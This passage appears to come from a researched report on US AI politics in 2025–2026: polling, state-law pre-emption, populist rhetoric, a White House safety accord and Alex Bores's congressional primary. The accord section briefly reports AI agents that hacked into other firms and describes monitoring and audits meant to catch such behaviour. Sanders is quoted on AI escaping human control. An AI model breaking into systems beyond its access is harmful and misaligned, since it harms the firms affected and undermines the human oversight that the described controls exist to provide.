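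Annenberg did not ask about catastrophe, and both surveys came before September. A rise in fear after the September warnings would not show whether people were weighing the warnings or just reacting to the coverage, because a sensible person who heard that insiders were alarmed would also become more worried. Polls taken after the news moves on would be more revealing. If fear of extinction falls back within months although nobody has answered the warnings, people were probably reacting to the coverage.

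Counter-arguments are a harder test of people's views, but AI pollsters have rarely used them. They could copy Gilens and colleagues' experiment on disaster prevention by presenting the best case for a pause alongside the best case against it. Slingshot Strategies' interviews suggest that some views would change. People mostly opposed AI in war when discussing it in general, but a plurality expressed support after hearing that the American military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran. Organised deliberation gives people more time to hear both sides.

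Pollsters have mainly asked whether people would accept sacrifices that fall on someone else. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. In a Blue Rose Research survey, 58% put help for displaced workers ahead of incentives for innovation, even if it limited technology companies' profits, and 20% chose the incentives. Losing ground to other countries is a more serious sacrifice. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters preferred careful development to advancing rapidly and staying ahead of countries such as China. But nearly half of Trump's voters told Public First that the United States should not fall behind other countries even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, so some of the support for caution depends on the alternative.

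The most demanding question would probably be about medicine. Of the 13 areas in Annenberg's survey, medical research was the only one where more Americans expected AI to do good than harm, by 57% to 16%. Pollsters could ask whether people would accept a pause that delayed new treatments by five years, and vary the length of the delay and the enforcer. Jacobs and Matthews' work on discounting suggests that people who refused might distrust the enforcer rather than be indifferent to the danger.

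## The American fight over state AI laws and the populist language around it

Most Americans want AI companies to move carefully, but Congress has passed no general law requiring it. State legislatures have written their own rules, and since 2025 the Trump administration and much of the industry have tried to override them with a national rule, which is called pre-emption. They have tried legislation, an executive order and a federal agency. By December 2026 none of these had produced a national rule, and the leading bill in Congress was moving towards protecting the stricter state laws.

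### From Paris to the Senate

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's position at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the four priorities he named: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI and helping workers share in the growth. He also said AI would "never replace human beings", according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*.

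Vance's best-known line was that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also said this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", a caveat that Hodges (2025) quoted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. Free-market groups liked the speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people shouldn't need official approval to try something new.

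In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed the President's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known about the ban when she voted for it. Supporters in the Senate tied the ban to federal broadband money, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly agreed to a five-year version before turning against it. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

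That count exaggerates how many senators opposed pre-emption. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the campaign for the ban, voted to remove it once it was sure to fail. The vote does show that by the end almost no senator wanted to defend the ban in public. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, gave Weigel (2025) a populist explanation in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. He said that people want AI but also want protection from abuse, while the industry "controls this White House". Greene objected on federalist grounds, writing that states must keep the right to make their own laws "on AI and anything else".

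### The case for one national rule

A large AI model is much the same product in every state. If a developer can't sensibly build one version for Connecticut and another for Utah, the strictest big state may set the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote for its legislators. The gravest dangers also cross state borders. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who opposes broad pre-emption, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

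Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, made the practical case at the same event. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but also restrict the personal information they could use to do so. States may also define an AI product differently. He argued that the costs of complying are hardest on small firms, and that some may leave the states where compliance is most difficult.

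The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Only the enacted laws are binding, and few companies can be subject to all of them. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. If the extra revenue were half as large, the total would fall to about $320 billion. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the trade group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

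The industry's other main argument is competition with China. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for the industry's largest super PAC, asked Weigel whether Americans would rather have the United States or China in control of the transition to an AI economy. The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A ban on training larger models would slow American companies directly. Requiring companies to publish a safety plan and report accidents takes some staff time, but seems unlikely on its own to make the country lose its lead.

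These arguments support a national standard much better than they support the ten-year ban, which would have removed state rules without replacing them. Schruers himself said that pre-emption "for its own sake" was not the objective. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also wants a national law, but one that matches the strongest state protections and leaves the courts to settle direct conflicts. Fiefia replies that states can try different approaches first, so that Congress has something tested to copy.

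### Lawsuits and broadband money

Supporters of pre-emption tried again in Congress in November 2025, and Republicans split publicly over it. On 11 December, President Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), describes American leadership in AI as a source of security and "dominance across many domains".

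A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump used lawsuits and federal funding. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), he told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. He also told officials to look for state laws that force AI models to alter truthful answers, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Eventually, he wanted Congress to pass a single standard that would protect children and respect copyright, among other things, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*.

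The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders thought the order had "neutered" the states. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), they argued that Trump had served economic elites at the expense of consumers and so given up his claim to populism. States kept legislating, however, so "neutered" was too strong. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

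The pressure worked in some places. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a 2024 Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements.

In Utah, Fiefia had proposed a bill for developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. (Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would need about 116 days for that.) Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and employees who exposed problems would have gained a right to sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts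 that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and that the Senate did not pass the bill. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. The White House's opposition evidently didn't ruin his candidacy, though the result doesn't prove that voters wanted his AI bill.

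In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened a third route to overriding state AI laws. It asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to do this.

### A ceiling or a floor

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too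 little about advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, has since called three years "a lifetime in AI".

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, was narrower. It would cover only developers above the 10^26 threshold, which Utah's bill also uses. States could not place new duties on these developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI and apply their general laws.

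On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that turns the bill's ceiling on state rules into a floor, so that states could set stricter rules than the federal ones but not weaker ones. If federal law gave companies 30 days to report an incident, for example, a state could require a report within 15 days but could not allow more than 30. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's new version would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

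Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January. But they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto. A floor would also give Schruers's members little of what they wanted, since companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as "more protective", which is hard when a law is stricter on audits but looser on reporting.

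### Oligarchs and hoaxes

Critics of the industry on the left and right describe it in similar terms. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, toured the country in 2025 under the slogan "Fighting Oligarchy". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021. Steve Bannon, who advised Trump in his first term, told an audience in September 2026 that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

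Bannon was speaking in Washington on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, held by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI. Nearly 300 people came to hear politicians, actors, clergy and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders, who spoke just before Bannon, said the public had had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution and that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

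Sanders and Bannon agreed about the companies but disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump and President Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty that would pause the development of advanced AI. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. He also wanted to send Chinese nationals in American AI laboratories back to China. A treaty needs China's cooperation and probably some exchange of technical information to check that both sides comply. The United States could therefore hardly adopt both proposals, and the two men's alliance can block a law that favours the industry more easily than it can write its own.

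Trump's language that week was also populist, but it cast the people warning about AI as the self-serving elite. On 14 September, he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes the posts at length. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In another post, he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was happy about it. The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* reproduces that post.

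Some of this populist language contained an argument. Vance said that AI companies asking for regulation looked "like a bit of a Trojan Horse", according to The National Memo's *'High IQ' Trump Says Nobody But He Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Large companies do sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Trump instead asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Stan (2026) in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. The two suspicions don't fit together well, because a company that hopes to profit from regulation doesn't expect to be ruined by it.

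Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave reporters a milder version, saying Trump only meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". A columnist for Townhall (2026), a conservative site, called the alarm a "moral panic" and compared it to the Salem witch trials. The columnist accepted that some specific regulations are necessary, but praised Trump for refusing to "pander to the mob" and quoted Burke's line that a representative owes voters his judgement. Burke's argument supports Trump only if he has considered the question, and the columnist didn't discuss how Trump reached his view.

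### What "AI populism" means

The journalist Jasmine Sun popularised the term "AI populism" for this mood in *AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, 2026), which she published in April after attackers had twice targeted the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She defines it as a worldview that treats AI as both a normal technology and "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold it believe billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public to cut jobs and monitor the population. They care little whether ChatGPT is useful or self-driving cars are safer.

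Sun argues that caring a lot about AI no longer goes with knowing a lot about it. She thinks most people now entering the debate will use AI to argue for things they already wanted, making "because AI" a political justification like "because China" before it. Her friends in the industry complain that blocking a data centre only moves it to another country. She thinks they're probably right, but that people with no other way to influence AI will still try to block data centres. She expects the conflict to end peacefully only if a large policy package addresses the public's main fears and shares out the gains from AI.

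*The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes Sun's definition beside an objection from Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour. Merchant argues that the attitude isn't specific to AI and would call it populism, without the "AI". He says most people see AI as an extension of an economy that was already unfair, and aren't adopting a new worldview about a plot by billionaires. *AI Populism is Coming*, a direct reply to Sun, argues instead that the populism that matters will come from politicians who use anxiety about AI to win power, and that resisting the technology will be incidental. It predicts that some will have a real programme, such as funds to retrain workers, while others will attack the technology companies at rallies but take their money and vote the way the companies want.

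The September assembly fits all three accounts, since Sanders and Bannon each linked AI to a cause he had supported for years. But the accounts make different predictions. If Merchant is right, regulating AI models won't calm people who are angry about wages and rents. The distinction between real and sham programmes is the most useful for judging politicians, because anyone can check it by comparing a politician's speeches with their votes. By that test, Hawley has gone beyond rhetoric. In September 2025, he and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to submit it to a federal testing programme before release.

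### Does the anger crowd out technical debate?

Many people who work on AI policy fear that populist language displaces technical content. Researchers could test this well with a content analysis, coding hundreds of speeches and hearings to check whether technical content falls as attacks on elites increase. A much cruder test is to check whether the speakers in a few speeches explained how harm would occur, proposed a measure and acknowledged its drawbacks.

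| Speech | How harm would come about | Measure | Cost admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, Paris, February 2025 | Too much caution stifles innovation | Avoid excessive regulation | Some safety concerns remain |
| Sanders, Washington, September 2026 | Companies chasing profit build AI that escapes human control | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China | None in press reports |
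| Bannon, Washington, September 2026 | Untrusted executives gain power, and China gains American technology | Cut China off from American chips and laboratories, then regulate at home | None in press reports |

The last column is weak evidence against Sanders and Bannon, because WYSO and Curi printed only selected quotations and either man may have talked about costs. The measures are quite specific, particularly the ban, for which Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar were about to introduce a bill. The causal accounts lack detail. "AI escapes human control" describes an outcome but not the steps leading to it, and a legislator who wants to prevent it needs to know which step a rule could stop. Vance was no more specific about which safety rules would stop which inventions.

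Populists can do better than this when they have more space. In September 2026, The New Republic published an essay by a former Virginia congressman who was running for the House again. In populist terms, he described Trump's executive order as Big Tech's "return on political investment". He also argued for liability law by comparing AI to lawnmowers, which people can trust because a manufacturer must pay when one injures its owner. In one sentence, he proposed a measure and explained how it would work in terms any voter could follow. He had planned to avoid AI for the first months of his campaign, but voters raised it at every event in his first week.

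Johnson was the clearest about the downsides of regulation. He told CNN that a moratorium on AI would let China overtake the United States, then said the same of any attempt by Congress to "race in" and regulate. That argument treats a 15-day deadline for incident reports like a halt to development. The claim about China also works as a slogan, so opponents of regulation can crowd out detail as easily as supporters can.

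Bills are better evidence than speeches because technical debate takes effect through them. In 2025, Congress was debating a ban on state AI rules, and the ban contained no safety standards. By the end of 2026, it was debating training thresholds, audits and whether state rules on incident reporting should remain. More than two dozen House members from both parties had also formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to bring in outside experts when an AI system malfunctions. The debate became more detailed during the same months that anger grew. AI companies' warnings and a series of security failures probably did much to increase both, so this doesn't prove that anger helped. But it does count against the stronger claim that legislators can't do technical work while crowds are denouncing oligarchs. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest something similar about ordinary readers, whose concern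 about present harms persisted when they read about catastrophe.

The plainest case of a technical debate that somebody cut short is in Utah, where officials in Washington did it by letter.

### Did popular anger save the state laws?

The opposite claim is that without the anger there would have been no technical provisions to debate. If the ten-year ban had become law in July 2025, states could have enforced few AI rules of their own until 2035. That September, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act have much the same design. Congress had written nothing comparable, so the ban would have removed the main place where lawmakers were developing these rules.

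It is less clear that popular anger defeated the ban. Sanders and Schneier note that more than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted both state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy, but few voters were thinking about the issue. The House had passed the ban so quietly that Greene did not notice it. State officials, who had their own powers to defend, and children's safety groups fought it hardest that June. Attorneys general from 40 states urged the Senate to remove it. Public opinion made the opponents' case easier because no senator expected to lose votes by agreeing with them.

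Anger better explains later events. By November 2025, candidates were winning elections on promises to restrain AI and data centres, and Republicans who might have backed Trump on pre-emption were hearing from their own voters. In August 2026, the political reporter David Weigel found no campaign in either party promoting a high-tech future, and he described an electorate that wanted candidates to protect what it had (*The year tech started losing*, Weigel, 2026). Trahan's floor came two weeks after her party won both chambers. The anger seems to have worked much as Mayor Vellucci's did in Cambridge, by making the subject hard to ignore, but other people wrote the rules.

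The populist language also protected state laws regardless of their quality. Voters who hear that "Big Tech" wants to abolish state AI laws have a good reason to be suspicious, but they learn nothing about whether a particular law works. The contradictory age-check rules that Schruers cited are a real defect, and when politics is framed as oligarchs against the people, legislators find it hard to fix such defects without looking as if the industry had bought them.

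### The President signs an accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an agreement on controlling that danger, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. He compared the one-page document to a constitution and called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

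According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during and after training, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor would check it again. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

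The accord created no new legal duties (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The signatories agreed, however, that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the President's leadership.

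On 14 September Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a clever president, but fifteen days later he was endorsing outside audits. His position on legislation had not changed, and he still described AI as a race with one winner.

He may have been following public opinion. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, when most Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. But he also had other reasons to act, since AI agents from several companies had recently hacked into other firms, and some of the companies were themselves asking for controls. If he was following the polls, he did so only in part, because voters had favoured mandatory standards by a wide margin and the ones he gave them were voluntary.

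That is roughly what one would expect from a leader whose voters care about a danger but don't follow the details. Voters will notice a signing ceremony with the leaders of six technology companies, but far fewer will notice that the promises aren't binding. A politician gets most of the available credit from the visible part of a safeguard, and making it compulsory would mean a fight with the industry for little extra reward. In this case the accord didn't save his party's majorities, though nobody can say how the party would have done without it.

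Work on the accord continued after the election, which suggests that it was more than a campaign gesture. On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and agreed dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. The companies will pay their own auditors, as they do for their accounts, but auditors of accounts work to standards that the law enforces.

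## The 2026 congressional primary of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a computer scientist in the New York State Assembly, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. He was best known for writing and sponsoring the RAISE Act, a law on catastrophic AI risk that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. AI investors and executives funded an $8 million campaign against him, and groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent more than twice as much to help him. He lost by about four percentage points.

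### What the RAISE Act requires

The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version closely follows California's 2025 law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

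| | Bill the legislature passed | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models | Developers of advanced models with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Publish safety protocols and avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks |
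| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The bill defined mass casualties as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, while California's law sets the threshold at more than 50. Both thresholds exclude most of the harms people complain about, such as biased hiring software or a chatbot that endangers one user, but cover events such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

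Smaller developers of advanced models have lighter duties. Before releasing a new model, they must publish its intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions on its use, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and the attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to report. Private citizens can't sue under the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

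For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of that, so the law relies mainly on publicity. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so Bores was asking voters to credit him for a safeguard that was not yet in force and whose purpose was to prevent a kind of disaster they had not experienced.

### Two networks with AI money

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Other politicians could see that they might lose an election if they opposed the industry.

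Leading the Future brought this approach to AI in August 2025. It raised $125 million, mostly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Leading the Future (2025) describes its aim as a "consistent national regulatory framework" in place of separate state rules. It passes money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

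Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) points out that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. This restriction matters less than it appears to, because a donation that pays for staff and lobbying frees other donors' money for campaign ads.

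Voters who judge candidates by who supports them would have found this race confusing. Bores campaigned against "AI oligarchs", but he received millions of dollars' worth of help from a network funded by an AI company. Another group supporting him, Dream NYC, got most of its money from two people who work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

### What the ads told voters

Think Big's first ad, in December 2025, was about AI policy. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* quotes its claims that Bores would let "dysfunctional bureaucrats" regulate AI, and that this would "crush innovation", "cost New York jobs" and "fail to keep people safe". These are mostly predictions that can't yet be called false, but they look exaggerated for a law that covers a few very large companies, most of which already have similar duties in California.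 The ad didn't mention Hochul's more precise complaint that the bill wasn't clear enough about what developers had to do.

In the same ad, Think Big said groups "funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing Bores. Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent $100,000 supporting Bores in his first Assembly race in 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), and The Intercept (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried's brother had co-hosted a fundraiser for Bores. Popular Information calls the ad's claim inaccurate because Bores's donors merely came from the effective altruism movement, which Bankman-Fried had once supported. But the ad was misleading mainly because it presented three-year-old support as current, when Bankman-Fried was already in prison.

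A month later, Think Big turned to immigration, claiming that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Bores had worked for the data company Palantir, which has a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. His time at Palantir overlapped with the contract, City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports, but Bores said he never worked on it and had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department project. The overlap in dates doesn't support the claim that he built technology for ICE. Several current and former Palantir employees called the campaign opportunistic, and some thought it misrepresented his record, according to Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*.

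Bores sent Think Big a letter demanding that it withdraw the ad. Josh Vlasto, who helps run both Think Big and Leading the Future, instead demanded that Bores fully explain his work at Palantir. Vlasto also had to explain why a Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, had given money to Leading the Future's Republican arm. In a heavily Democratic district, attacking Bores over deportations was more promising than attacking him over state bureaucrats. By late January, Think Big had spent $326,000 on the immigration ad and nearly $120,000 on the earlier one about AI.

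Bores's supporters did talk about the RAISE Act. In one ad, Public First's Democratic super PAC told viewers that he "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote the law to "hold big tech accountable". The ad describes his purpose fairly but leaves out which companies the law covers, what they must report and how much Hochul changed. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about Bores. In one, Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. In another, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores". The third presented him as a champion of the working class.

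Reporters described about seven ads from the race, some of which may be versions of one another. At least four mentioned AI, and two dealt with the law, one supporting it and one opposing it. None of the quoted lines explains what the law requires of developers. The sample is small, and it is unrepresentative because reporters pick the most striking ads.

Elsewhere, voters heard even less about AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads "often do not mention AI at all". Leading the Future funded an ad calling a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior" and another praising a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, because he "fought back against MAGA". When NBC News examined the two networks' ads in the year's earliest primaries, in Texas and North Carolina, none had mentioned AI.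 Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes some exceptions from Public First, which ran ads about a child safety bill, a national AI law and keeping advanced chips from foreign adversaries.

Both networks probably wanted grateful allies in Congress and chose whatever message would help elect them in each district. Most voters want stricter AI regulation, which gives the network opposing it an obvious reason to avoid the subject, but Public First, which supports it, often left AI out too. Most of this money paid for arguments about Trump, jobs and character, so it did little to inform voters about AI policy.

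The campaign against Bores was partly an exception, because it gave him national press coverage and a reason to talk about his law. He said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in HR NEWS, 2026). Voters probably heard more about AI regulation than they would have without the super PACs, but much of what they heard was about who had taken whose money.

### Why Bores lost

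Lasher won 39.1% of the vote on 23 June, and Bores won about 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, took 10.8%, public health specialist Nina Schwalbe took 7.1%, and George Conway, a former Republican who campaigned on impeaching Trump, took 6.1%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of Our Time"*.

The two sides spent similar amounts, which weakens the most obvious explanation for Bores's defeat, Leading the Future's money. Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf, according to NDTV Profit. A group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen added $3.3 million and Dream NYC $2.5 million, for a total of about $21 million. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that Lasher had at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. With the $8 million spent against Bores, the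 total on Lasher's side was at least $18 million.

Bores also gained ground while the attacks were running. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November to 31% the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind. Polls in May had him at most four points behind, and some had him ahead. The polls can't show whether the attacks helped him by making him better known, or whether he rose despite them because his allies were also spending.

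The attacks may have decided the race. The margin was about four points, so they would have changed the result if they moved a little over two voters in every hundred from Bores to Lasher. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that campaign ads and canvassing usually persuade very few people in general elections. Primaries are different, because all the candidates belong to the same party and voters have less information to guide their choice.

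Local politics explains the result at least as well. Lasher had been Hochul's policy director and had worked for Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring after representing parts of Manhattan in Congress for 34 years. Hochul and Nadler both endorsed him, as did other senior Democrats in the city. Lasher represented the West Side in the Assembly and Bores the East Side, so each had his own base. Lasher promised to turn the Democrats into a proper opposition to Trump, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*. That was probably closer to what most voters in the district were thinking about.

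The low priority voters gave AI would have hurt Bores most, because he had built his campaign around the issue. He proposed independent safety tests, a possible emergency shutdown of AI development, and payments to displaced workers from taxes on AI. But voters who cared about AI could also choose Lasher, who supported a national moratorium on building data centres and insurance for workers whose wages fall. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" interested in the seat that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

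Bores's defeat provides little evidence about whether voters would punish a politician for opposing AI safeguards, since neither leading candidate ran on opposing them. To test that, researchers would need a race in which two otherwise similar candidates differed mainly on a safeguard, or a survey of this district's voters about what decided their choice.

The race is somewhat more useful for judging whether voters credit leaders for prevention. Public First spent heavily to tell a whole district about Bores's law, but there was no uninformed comparison group, as there would have been in the experiment Healy and Malhotra proposed. Bores's rise in the polls could reflect credit for the law, but also name recognition and resentment of the super PAC.

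One primary in a wealthy, safely Democratic part of Manhattan also can't show how voters in a Republican or swing district would react. The campaign's wider purpose was to warn other politicians, and the result doesn't show whether it succeeded, because election returns wouldn't record a legislator's decision to quietly drop an AI bill after watching $8 million of attack ads.

### The networks' record in November

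The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, 42% of it ($21.3 million) for or against Bores. They then grew much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash across its network. Brockman had cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and the group's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he wouldn't give again.

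Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 (85%) won in NDTV Profit's early count, with two races still to be called. Many were in safe seats. A group that backed 48 candidates who each already had an 85% chance of winning would expect about 41 victories even if its support changed no votes. Leading the Future could also lose badly when it took a larger risk, as it did after spending more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in strongly Republican South Carolina.

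Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote far-reaching state AI laws. Their victories show that writing such a law needn't end a political career, even after the campaign against Bores. However, Leading the Future didn't target either of them, since Bores was the only candidate it had opposed by the time of his primary. The victories also don't show that voters chose Wiener and Rutinel because of their AI laws.

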